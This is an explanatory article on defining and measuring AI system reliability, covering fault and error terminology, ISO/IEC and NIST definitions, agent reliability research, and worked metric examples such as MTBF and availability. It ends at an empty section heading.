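# Reliability of AI systems: how it is defined and measured under internal faults and over time

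## What is reliability, and what can go wrong inside an AI system?

Reliability is a system's ability to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. This definition follows the entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers applied the idea to telephone exchanges and aircraft long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Like those older systems, an AI system runs on chips that wear out and programs that contain bugs. It also contains a trained model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer's instructions, which makes it harder to state what the system should do in every case. Assessing its reliability means asking whether it keeps working when one of its own parts fails, and whether it still works after many hours, runs or months.

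### From fault to error to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Most of them follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. A fault is dormant until some input or condition makes it produce an error, at which point it becomes active.

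A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through its layers. Suppose, for example, that one weight has the value 0.5, stored in a common 16-bit format called bfloat16, and that a particle of cosmic radiation flips one of its bits. The flipped bit is the fault, and it stays dormant until a computation reads that weight. This can take a while in some large models, which send each piece of text through only a few blocks of weights.

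Once a computation uses the weight, it produces a wrong activation, the intermediate number that one layer passes to the next. This wrong activation is the error, and its size depends on which bit flipped. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight from 0.5 to about 0.504. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the arithmetic in later layers may then overflow into infinities or "not a number" values. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how these values spread onward and destabilise the model's internal representations.

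In the last step, a language model produces its answer by scoring every possible next word and picking one of the high-scoring ones. If it still picks the right word despite an error, the user sees no difference and no failure has occurred. If it picks a wrong word, the answer may go wrong from there on. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never reach the output. The system may contain redundancy, whether deliberate or accidental, or something may overwrite the damaged part of its state before it affects the result. The task also matters. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that a disturbance that is catastrophic for one task can disappear in another.

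Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the memory chip alone, the radiation is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. When the chip returns the wrong value, it has failed, and that failure is a fault in the model that relies on it. The model's wrong answer may then be a fault inside an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling software tools), and the agent may book the wrong flight.

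Not all papers use these terms the same way. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping the training of large models running, lists three outcomes of an error: no effect, silent data corruption (a wrong result that raises no alarm), and failures such as crashes and unresponsive systems. It therefore doesn't count a silently wrong answer as a failure, although the 2004 definitions do once the answer reaches the user. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software-engineering vocabulary that reverses the order of the first two terms, so that a fault is the manifestation of an error in a program. Readers should check the definitions before comparing failure counts from two papers.

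Failures also differ in form. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish content failures, where the output is wrong, from timing failures, where it comes too early or too late. They also distinguish failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. For example, a chatbot that returns an error message after thirty seconds and one that immediately returns a fluent but false answer have both failed, but only the first failure comes with a warning.

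### The parts of a deployed system

The hardware consists of accelerators, which are chips that do the model's arithmetic in parallel, and their memory, network links, power and cooling. Accelerators can stop working or miscalculate without reporting an error. The model's weights are stored in that memory and on disk, where a flipped bit or a damaged file changes the model until someone reloads a clean copy.

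The numerical and serving software runs on top of the hardware. It includes compilers that translate the model into chip instructions, libraries for matrix arithmetic, the inference engine that runs the model, and routers that send each request to a server. In August 2025, three faults in this layer, not in the model weights, degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how one fault put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. InfoQ (2025) traces that symptom to a misconfigured group of servers and reports that a separate routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu of Microsoft attribute about 60% of the serious incidents in their data to the inference engine.

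Other parts supply the model with its inputs. Data pipelines collect and format them. If a pipeline starts delivering temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model trained on Celsius, the predictions will degrade even though every program in the pipeline runs normally. Retrieval systems look up documents for the model to use, and memory stores keep an agent's notes between steps. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies faults from agent software and places 67 under context and memory. Only 8 of these involve storing or retrieving material; in the other 59, the software parses or interprets an input wrongly. These counts cover faults that developers have found, so they don't measure how often a running agent encounters one.

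Finally, the external tools and services that an agent calls, such as search engines, databases and models hosted by other companies, can time out, change their format or return nonsense. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that draw on several model providers, the most dangerous failures are overwhelmingly silent, with the service returning the standard web code for success along with corrupted content. Ordinary monitoring misses these failures because it only checks whether a server responded.

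### Random faults, design faults and wrong predictions

Engineers treat hardware and software differently because the two fail in different ways. A random hardware fault affects one unit at an unpredictable time. An operator with thousands of similar chips cannot predict which will fail next but can measure how many fail per year. A second chip is a useful backup because it will probably not fail in the same hour as the first. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, attributes random hardware failures to degradation. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objected that a bit flip caused by stray radiation is random but involves no degradation.

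Design faults produce what the standards call systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) defines these as failures that consistently occur under particular conditions and whose cause lies in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. Every copy of a program contains the same bug, so a second copy given the same input fails too. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program access a shared variable at the same time.

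The two classes are harder to separate in practice. Most design faults that survive in large programs become active only under a rare combination of inputs and internal states, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, so the resulting failures look random to an operator who cannot reproduce that combination. The third of Anthropic's faults was an existing compiler bug that became active when the company deployed new code for choosing words. Hardware faults can also stay dormant. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most silent corruption in large training runs to latent defects that act only under certain conditions, or after enough stress over the hardware's life.

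A trained model's wrong prediction is neither clearly a random hardware fault nor clearly a systematic design fault. It is not a random hardware fault, because no part has broken. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, observes that a model which has stopped learning is deterministic, so it will get the same input wrong every time. Design faults also behave this way, but a programmer can usually find and correct a bug, whereas a wrong prediction comes from millions of weights together, and retraining to fix one mistake may introduce others. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) separates the model's own errors from faults in the hardware and software that execute it, and leaves only the latter to existing safety standards. *VEDLIoT* (2022), from a project on deep learning in small connected devices, goes further, arguing that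 because deep learning is probabilistic, software can no longer be assumed to have only systematic faults.

Pai's account shows where the probability comes from. Let Pr(x) be the frequency with which input x occurs in use, and let w(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

probability of failure = sum over all inputs x of w(x) × Pr(x).

The pattern of zeros and ones is fixed by the model, while the frequencies depend on where the model is used. Suppose a traffic-sign detector misses every sign in fog and no others. If 1% of the signs it passes are in fog, its failure probability is 1%. On a coast where 20% are in fog, it is 20%. Language models usually add some randomness when they pick words, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one another time. In that case w(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula still works.

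Khlaaf doubts that such figures are very useful. She argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design problems that cause the failures. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, accept that learned components fail systematically, but argue that some faults will certainly remain and that engineers have good methods for estimating how often use will activate them. Pai's formula supports Kläs and colleagues only on the point that the probability exists. It also shows why nobody should treat that probability like the failure rate of a chip. The probability holds only for the stated mix of inputs, and identical copies of the model make identical mistakes. The mistakes also cluster, since a detector that misses a sign in one video frame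 will probably miss it in the next.

Any statement about reliability should therefore include the mix of inputs. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes as a specification of the inputs a program meets and their relative frequencies. Testers can estimate reliability in the field by drawing test cases in those proportions, because a different mix would measure reliability for a use that may never occur.

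### The measures

The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a system performs as required from the start up to time t. Electropedia's entry for *reliability* as a measure (2015) also calls it the survival function. R(t) usually starts at 1 and never increases.

The failure rate λ(t), also called the hazard, describes how fast it falls. Among systems that have survived to time t, it is the probability of failing in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. The two are linked by

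R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx),

and if the rate is constant this becomes R(t) = exp(−λt). Musa and Ackerman use a constant rate for software that nobody changes and whose operational profile also stays the same. The rate rises when parts wear out and falls when developers find and repair faults.

The mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average operating time from one failure to the next. If the failure rate λ is constant and repairs leave the system as good as new, the MTBF equals 1/λ. A system with an MTBF of 1,000 hours then has a rate of 0.001 failures per hour, and a 24-hour run succeeds with probability exp(−0.024), or about 97.6%. The chance of running for the full 1,000 hours without a failure is exp(−1), or about 37%, so the MTBF is not a guaranteed lifetime. Some industries also count repair time in the MTBF, and IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures*, a glossary for the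 drilling industry, warns that the two usages are not at all the same.

Availability is the share of time that the system is ready for use. Over a long period, it equals the mean time up divided by the sum of the mean time up and the mean time down. If each repair in the example takes two hours, availability is 1,000/1,002, or about 99.8%. A second system that fails every 10 hours on average and restarts in 72 seconds has the same availability, but it has only about a 9% chance of completing a 24-hour run without interruption. The difference matters little to someone sending short questions to a chatbot, but it matters to someone running an agent overnight, unless the agent can resume where it stopped.

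Some functions act only when called on, so their failures should be measured per demand rather than per hour. Kläs and colleagues take this distinction from IEC 61508. Collision avoidance works continuously and gets a target failure rate, while a manual safety shutdown works on demand and gets a target probability of failure on demand. A single call to a software tool is a demand in this sense. If each call fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the probability that all 100 calls in a task succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

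### Three clocks and the amount of use

The t in these formulas can stand for more than clock time. Electropedia allows calendar time, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is stated. For AI, the handbook entry *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues, adds calls to an algorithm and the length of a conversation with a chatbot. Three measures matter most, and different things go wrong on each.

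Running time within a task restarts at zero with each new task. Programs that run for a long time can leak memory, leave files locked and accumulate rounding errors. Avižienis and colleagues call this software aging, and a restart clears much of it. An agent's own mistakes also build up as it works.

Accumulated use is the total number of hours, calls or miles, often summed over many copies of a system. This measure suits hardware because stress builds up with use. It also suits software because, as Musa and Ackerman point out, software can fail only when someone runs it.

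A system's calendar age increases even when the system is switched off. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a German stop-sign detector that is exposed to newly designed signs some years after its training, and they assume that the probability of such unfamiliar inputs rises with time. This is a form of drift, a change in the data or the world that a model is exposed to after training.

Converting a failure rate from one unit to another, such as from failures per call to failures per day, requires knowing how heavily people use the system. One failure per million calls means one failure a day for a service that handles a million calls daily, but one every 2.7 years for a service that handles a thousand calls daily.

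Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, expressed as a duration or a count. A number of failures has no meaning without it, because three failures in a thousand runs and three in ten million describe very different systems. Pai gives the example of an aircraft warning system that must detect no-entry signs on the ground. The safety analysis allowed 4 failures per 10,000 flights from missed signs, and Pai halved the allowance for the learned component because an average flight passes two such signs. Suppliers of ordinary software often don't know their exposure, since customers report failures but seldom report hours of use without failure. Musa and Ackerman proposed building meters into the product to count transactions or commands, and having customers send the reading with every failure report.

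## How do standards bodies and researchers define AI reliability?

Counting failures per hour or per call requires a definition of failure. Standards bodies and researchers define failure differently, so a system can be reliable under one definition but not another. Most of the relevant standards come from the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publish joint computing standards under the prefix ISO/IEC.

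### The definitions in the standards

The shortest definition is in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary for AI, which defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The definition doesn't mention a period of time or operating conditions, both of which are needed to calculate a failure rate. It also provides no way to compare a system that misbehaves once in a million requests with one that misbehaves once in ten.

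The wording is older than the AI vocabulary and comes from ISO/IEC 27000, a standard on information security. Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;Internet of Things&gt;* (2020) uses the same wording for networks of connected devices. When members of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI began to plan a method for assessing reliability, they had to add to this definition. Their proposal, ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* (2024), quotes the definition from ISO/IEC 22989 and introduces a separate "reliability level", which measures failure-free operation over a specified period under stated conditions.

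ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, contains two definitions of reliability. The first, labelled "cybersecurity", uses the information-security wording. The second, for systems, is the engineering definition from Electropedia, the ability "to perform as required, without failure" over a given interval and under given conditions. According to the notes, these conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance.

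The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the systems definition for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adds that reliability is a goal for the overall correctness of the system's operation, and that the period can be the system's entire lifetime. A model that performs as required in its first year but not in its third, because its input data have drifted, is reliable over the first year but not over its lifetime.

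ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), with the number 25010, is a model of quality for computing products of all kinds. Its general definition of reliability resembles the one for systems in ISO/IEC TS 5723, except that it rules out interruptions as well as failures. It then divides reliability into four parts:

- Faultlessness is the ability to perform the specified functions without fault in normal operation.
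- Availability is the ability to be up and accessible when someone needs the product.
- Fault tolerance is the ability to operate as intended despite hardware or software faults.
- Recoverability is the ability to restore the affected data and return to the desired state after an interruption or failure.

Availability results from the other three. Faultlessness determines how often the product fails, recoverability determines how long each outage lasts, and fault tolerance prevents some faults from causing an outage. The division also makes explicit what should happen after a chip or server breaks, which the one-sentence definitions leave unstated.

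ISO/IEC 25010 instead puts accurate results under "functional correctness", which is part of a separate quality, functional suitability. An evaluator can therefore record a wrong answer as a lack of functional correctness without lowering the reliability rating. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the faults that limit reliability often produce wrong answers too. A note to the reliability definition states that software does not wear out, and attributes its limited reliability to faults in requirements, design and implementation, and to changes in context.

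### Is robustness part of reliability?

ISO/IEC 22989 treats robustness, reliability and resilience separately, and defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. For ISO/IEC TS 5723, the committee softened "any" to "a variety of", and NIST adopted that version. NIST treats accuracy and robustness as separate contributors to a system's validity and trustworthiness. In its scheme, robustness covers uses that nobody initially anticipated and includes limiting harm to people when the system operates in an unexpected setting.

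ISO/IEC 25059, which adapts the general quality model to AI, makes robustness a fifth part of reliability, alongside parts such as fault tolerance. The draft of its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), calls an AI system robust to the extent that it can "maintain its level of functional correctness" under any circumstances. The same ISO/IEC subcommittee wrote both this draft and the vocabulary that separates reliability from robustness, so the disagreement is not simply between ISO and NIST. The subcommittee's 2024 outline also separates them, by excluding the correctness and robustness of outputs from what a reliability assessment determines.

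The two standards differ on who sets the conditions for judging reliability. For example, if a traffic-sign detector misses every sign in fog but its supplier specified clear weather, the misses count only against robustness under ISO/IEC TS 5723. Under ISO/IEC 25059, they count against reliability as well. If the supplier's stated conditions include some fog, the misses count against reliability under both standards. A supplier can therefore improve its reliability figure by narrowing the stated conditions under ISO/IEC TS 5723, but not under ISO/IEC 25059.

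Nobody can test whether a system will "maintain its level" of performance under all circumstances, and a failure rate is only meaningful for a known mix of inputs. A model that gets everything wrong in every setting would also meet this definition, because its level of performance never changes. A buyer would learn more from a separate reliability figure for each named set of conditions, including fog.

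Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC has changed its wording so far, although revisions are under way. According to a notice on the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The requested changes do not concern reliability. NIST's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the revision as in progress in August 2026.

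Two amendments to the AI vocabulary are in preparation. The first will add terms for generative AI, according to a notice from the German standards institute (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025), and its publication in Europe is planned for March 2027 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025). The second entered the work programme in October 2025, titled only "Amendment 2" (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*). Voting on the ISO/IEC 25059 draft closed in March 2026, and European publication is due in July 2027.

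### Does the classical definition work for AI agents?

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, see little difference between the engineering and AI definitions of reliability. Both concern performance over time and under given or varying conditions, but they differ in what "performance" means. Laws, standards and customers define performance for a technical system such as a pump, whereas AI developers have no agreed metric and usually measure success on a set of tasks. Flehmig and colleagues use the task success rate. They assume that hardware, software dependencies and external interfaces all work, so their definition of reliability covers failures that arise from the agent's own behaviour but not faults in the infrastructure it runs on.

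Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the classical definition does not transfer directly to agents, because it presupposes three things that are still ill-defined for them: failure, the operational profile and the operating conditions. An agent may reach the correct outcome by unsafe steps, or produce an acceptable-looking outcome that breaks an unwritten constraint, so failure is hard to define. An agent can also meet web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed, so the frequencies Pr(x) in Pai's formula for the probability of failure are unknown. The operating conditions are not fixed either, because the surrounding software, the data and the users' habits all change.

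Rabanser and colleagues describe their approach to reliability as a working operationalization, not a new definition. They measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour: consistency (whether it acts the same way when given the same task again), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how much harm its failures do). They leave out availability and maintainability because they see these as depending on the serving infrastructure. They expect formal definitions to develop alongside the measurements, much as software engineers counted defects before they had mature models of reliability.

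They also answer two objections. One is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, so measuring reliability separately would be redundant. They accept this for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. If one always fails on the same fifth, its operator can identify those tasks and give them to a person, which isn't possible if the other fails on a different fifth each time.

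The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for instance, should produce new ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that developers can reweight or drop any dimension that does not suit their application. This is sensible for one product, but overall scores built from different dimensions do not measure the same thing.

Their case against the classical definition is strongest for general-purpose agents. An airline that deploys a refund agent can define failure using its refund policy, specify the operating conditions by fixing the set of tools, and build an operational profile from logs of customer requests. The experiments by Rabanser and colleagues also depend on such specifications, because each benchmark comes with its own tasks, environment and criterion of success. The resulting scores hold for those benchmarks, which Rabanser and colleagues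 describe as a narrow slice of what agents face in practice.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the classical approach still works if a reliability claim states together what counts as a failure, the operating envelope and the evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, the mix of inputs, assumptions about the tools, expected drift and hostile conditions. They count unacceptable processes as failures as well as wrong outcomes, so an agent that gets the right result through an unauthorised action has failed. The evidence is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same, so a change of model, prompt or tool means retesting whatever it affects.

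They use the example of a maintenance assistant to show why failure needs to be defined for the whole system. The assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician has done the wrong thing even though no single component appears to have failed.

This approach addresses the difficulties that Rabanser and colleagues raise by limiting what anyone may claim. A claim applies only within its envelope, and an open-ended agent may spend much of its time outside it. A claim may also expire quickly. For example, the ISO/IEC outline describes a system that always calls the latest version of a commercial language model, and some past updates stopped the model from producing output in the required format. The user of such a system would have to retest it after every update, including unannounced ones.

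The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rabanser and colleagues write that they differ from a purely formal approach in the order of the steps, not the direction. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges. Their approach is practical now for the airline's refund agent. For an assistant that browses the open web for anyone, the objection about the operational profile still applies, because a written envelope does not show which requests will arrive.

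### Should unsound reasoning count as a failure?

Many generative systems write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Pan and colleagues also treat sound reasoning as part of the function such a system has to perform. They require the trace to follow from the available information, rest on checked sources, cover the constraints of the task and not contradict other runs when the system claims certainty. They count a correct answer after an invalid trace as a failure of reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and refers the question to a person.

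Checking a model's steps can reveal a faulty method behind a correct answer. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3. A tester who saw only the first answer would overestimate the model. Testing more fractions would expose the flaw through wrong answers alone, so inspecting the steps helps most when tests are few or wrong answers are rare.

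An invalid step is not necessarily a failure. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "error" for a wrong internal state that leaves the output correct. A written trace is text that the model produces, not the internal state itself, and it may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that a fluent trace can be a justification after the fact, so a check on whether the trace determined the conclusion is not a certificate.

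Measured reliability can change substantially depending on whether correct answers that follow an invalid trace count as successes. Suppose an agent answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 90 of those answers follow an invalid trace. Its reliability is 90% if all correct answers count and 81% if those 90 count as failures. If an automatic checker catches all 90 invalid traces but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 810 sound ones, its errors lower the measured figure further, to about 77%.

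An agent that refers every question to a person never invents a conclusion, but it is useless. Pan and colleagues count an abstention as a success only when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. Testers cannot easily tell whether a particular refusal was justified, so they should also report how many questions the agent answers.

Counting unsound reasoning as a failure is most convincing when users need the reasoning itself, as with a mathematical proof, or when a step in the reasoning authorises an action. For example, an agent may misread its instructions and still delete the right files, but the same misreading could later make it delete the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues grade such events by the consequences of the action. In other cases, testers can record unsound reasoning traces separately so that the failure count remains comparable with that of systems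 that write no trace.

### Three systems under each definition

Whether an AI system counts as reliable depends on the definition used, as three hypothetical systems show. The first misplaces the decimal point in every drug dose it calculates, but its server never goes down. The second calculates every dose correctly, but its server is down a tenth of the time. The third is an agent that completes the same booking task in four out of five runs.

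| Definition | Always wrong | Correct, but down 10% of the time | Succeeds in four runs out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Unreliable: consistent, but not as intended | Unclear | Unreliable: inconsistent |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 and NIST | Unreliable | Depends on the interval and the pattern of outages | 80% for one run, 33% for five in a row |
| ISO/IEC 25010 | Fully available; wrong doses may count only against functional correctness | 90% availability | May count against faultlessness or functional correctness |
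| ISO/IEC 25059 draft | As in 25010, with perfect robustness | As in 25010 | As in 25010; robustness unknown without a change of conditions |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Perfectly consistent | Outside their scope | Inconsistent |
| Pan and colleagues | Unreliable | Unreliable if the failure definition covers outages | 80%, minus unsound successes, plus justified abstentions |

The dose calculator fails the first two definitions because of the words "intended" and "as required". It does well on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measures because they designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They present these measures as a complement to accuracy, and the calculator shows why nobody should read a consistency score alone.

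The 90% availability figure is not enough to tell whether a hospital could use the correct model on the poor server. Frequent short outages and rare long ones can produce the same availability, but the frequent ones are far more likely to interrupt a given shift. ISO/IEC TS 5723 accounts for this difference by requiring a time interval, and ISO/IEC 25010 does so through faultlessness and recoverability.

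The 33% for the booking agent is 0.8⁵, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each run succeeds or fails independently. If all the failed runs occurred on days when the booking site had changed its layout, five runs on an ordinary day would almost certainly succeed, and five runs after a change would almost certainly fail. An 80% success rate would then describe neither kind of day, and the tester would have to include the site's layout in the stated operating conditions.

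## What do quality standards and EU law ask developers to measure?

A developer deciding which reliability figures to collect for an AI system can start with ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024). It follows the five parts of reliability in the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model for AI. It has only one sentence each on maturity (the older name for faultlessness), availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and each sentence refers the evaluator to the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 25023, a general standard for measuring software quality. Only the fifth part, robustness, comes with advice written for AI.

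That advice starts with normal operation. The evaluator describes a bounded domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, and tests the system across all of it, using simulated data where real data are scarce. The evaluator then tests the system with rare and abnormal events to find where it breaks. When the model's confidence score for an output is too low, a backup should take over, such as a queue for human staff, a simple rule or a second AI system. For this to work, the developer has to calibrate the scores on test data, so that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. The same part also recommends hardware that withstands common causes of failure.

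ISO/IEC TS 25058 covers backups and hardware failures outside its part on fault tolerance, where they would fit better, so an evaluator who reads only that part will miss them. Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults in a test, appears in yet another clause, on whether users can control the system. That clause uses it to check that functions such as handing control back to a person still work when something else has failed. ISO has marked the specification for revision.

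### The formulas in the software standard

The general software standard is changing too. The draft of its new edition, ISO/IEC's *Measurement of product quality* (2026), contains 14 reliability measures (clause 7.5 in the text, 7.6 in the table of contents). It recommends all 14 for evaluating reliability as a whole, but evaluators may adapt or drop a measure if they give the reason. It sets no pass marks, because acceptable values depend on the product and its users.

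Suppose an insurer runs an AI service that answers customers' questions about their policies, and schedules it to run for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. Three outages of one, two and three hours leave 714 hours of operation. The previous 30 days had four outages, also totaling six hours. The table applies the draft's formulas to this month, with invented figures for the faults, tests and backups.

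| Part | Measure | Formula in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultlessness | Fault resolution rate | Faults resolved ÷ faults detected | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
| | MTBF | Operation time ÷ failures | 714 h ÷ 3 = 238 h |
| | MTBF improvement | Current MTBF ÷ previous MTBF | 238 ÷ 178.5 = 1.33 |
| | Failure rate | Time in which failures are detected ÷ observation period | 6 h ÷ 720 h = 0.83% |
| | Failure rate improvement | Current rate ÷ previous rate | 0.83% ÷ 0.83% = 1 |
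| Availability | Product availability | Operation time provided ÷ operation time scheduled | 714 h ÷ 720 h = 99.2% |
| | Mean down time | Total down time ÷ breakdowns | 6 h ÷ 3 = 2 h |
| Fault tolerance | Fault avoidance | Fault patterns under control ÷ fault patterns that caused failures in testing | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| | Fault identification | Test cases that detected faults ÷ all test cases | 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 |
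| | Redundancy of components | Components duplicated ÷ components that need a duplicate | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| | Mean fault notification time | Average delay between detecting a fault and reporting it | (1 + 2 + 6) min ÷ 3 = 3 min |
| Recoverability | Mean recovery time | Total recovery time ÷ failures | 6 h ÷ 3 = 2 h |
| | Mean recovery time by component recovery level | The same, for the failed component alone | 4.5 h ÷ 3 = 1.5 h |
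| | Backup data completeness | Data items backed up regularly ÷ items that need backup | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 |

The "failure rate" in this table is the share of time taken up by outages. The term usually means the number of failures per hour, which here would be 1/238, or about 0.0042. The insurer's service failed less often than in the previous month, so its MTBF improved by a third, but the draft's failure rate stayed the same because the outages took up just as much time. A note in the draft suggests using this failure rate in a reliability model. If someone mistook 0.0083 for failures per hour, the model would predict an 82% chance of running for 24 hours without failure, instead of the 90% implied by the MTBF.

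The fault tolerance measures have a larger gap. They cover tests, spare parts and reporting delays, but none records how often the service kept running after a component broke. If 20 servers failed during the month and customers noticed only three of the failures, the fraction 17/20 would measure fault tolerance directly. The draft permits additional measures, so the insurer could define this one. The redundancy measure can also mislead, because it counts two servers as fully redundant even if they share a power supply and a single power cut would stop both. Fault identification is hard to interpret because a value of 0.05 can mean either a sound product or weak tests.

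### When the service answers on time but wrongly

Now suppose that an update in the second week leaves the service with last year's policy documents. For ten days the service has no outages, but 5% of its replies, though fluent and prompt, quote the wrong excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays). At 1,000 questions an hour, that makes 12,000 wrong replies.

If nobody logs these replies as failures, every figure in the table stays the same. The ISO/IEC draft's examples of reliability-related faults are crashes, data loss, errors during recovery and damaged data, and an engineer could reasonably decide that an outdated document is none of these. If the insurer does log the episode, counting it as one long failure lowers the MTBF from 238 to 178.5 hours, the same drop that an extra outage of zero length would cause, while counting it as 12,000 separate failures lowers the MTBF to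 3.6 minutes. The draft's failure rate rises from 0.83% to 34% if the whole ten days count as time in which failures are detected, although nobody detected anything until the end. Availability is 99.2% in every case.

Counting errors per request would suit this service better, but none of the 14 measures uses the number of requests. The service answered about 714,000 questions and got 12,000 wrong, an error rate of 1.7%.

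For functional correctness, the quality that covers wrong replies, ISO/IEC TS 25058 recommends evaluation on production data after release and lists several test methods, including metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. Metamorphic testing would not help the insurer much, because two wordings of the same question would produce the same outdated excess. A panel of experts with the current policy would spot the error. If they checked 100 random replies a day, they would have a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one wrong reply on the first day.

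ISO/IEC may add formal requirements for this kind of check. In spring 2026, national bodies were voting on whether to start developing a standard for certifying the functional correctness of AI systems, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

### A draft standard for failure statistics

The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI is also writing a technical specification on reliability alone, TS 25570. It began as preliminary project 42118, which produced the August 2024 outline with the "reliability level". Two months later the subcommittee asked national bodies to vote on the project in the proposal *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

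Under the proposal, an evaluator would collect a system's failure log, fit a statistical model to it and estimate how likely the system is to run without failure for a given time. The method builds on measures such as mean time between failures (MTBF) from the 2016 edition of the software standard. According to the proposal, engineers have well-established measures for ordinary software but still need them for AI.

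The ISO/IEC outline assigns a reliability level to each mode of operation and calls the combination the reliability of the system, but it has no formula for combining them. The choice of formula matters when some modes are more reliable than others. If the insurer's service succeeds on 99% of questions and 80% of claims filed on a customer's behalf, and questions make up 95% of its use, the average weighted by use is 98%, which would badly mislead someone who only wants to file a claim.

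More importantly, the method does not assess whether outputs are correct, because the proposal keeps the outline's rule of leaving that to testing. Yet the proposal also cites a clause of the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, that describes reliability as the ability to deliver predictions and decisions "consistently correctly". The outline also counts it as a reliability failure when an agent that schedules client meetings proposes overlapping ones, which is surely an incorrect output.

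The most sensible way to reconcile these passages is to assume that someone other than the evaluator decides which outputs are failures, and the reliability assessment then estimates how often they occur. On this reading, the insurer's 12,000 wrong replies affect the estimate only if a separate check has found and logged them. An evaluator with an incomplete log will therefore overestimate reliability, however good the statistics are. The August outline included a warning that malformed outputs can cause failures in the larger systems that AI is often part of, but the October proposal omits it.

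ISO/IEC recorded TS 25570 as a working draft on 27 May 2026. At this early stage, both the measures and the exclusion of correctness could still change. The proposal's timetable ends in May 2027 and places every earlier milestone in 2025, so the project appears to be late.

### Checks after deployment

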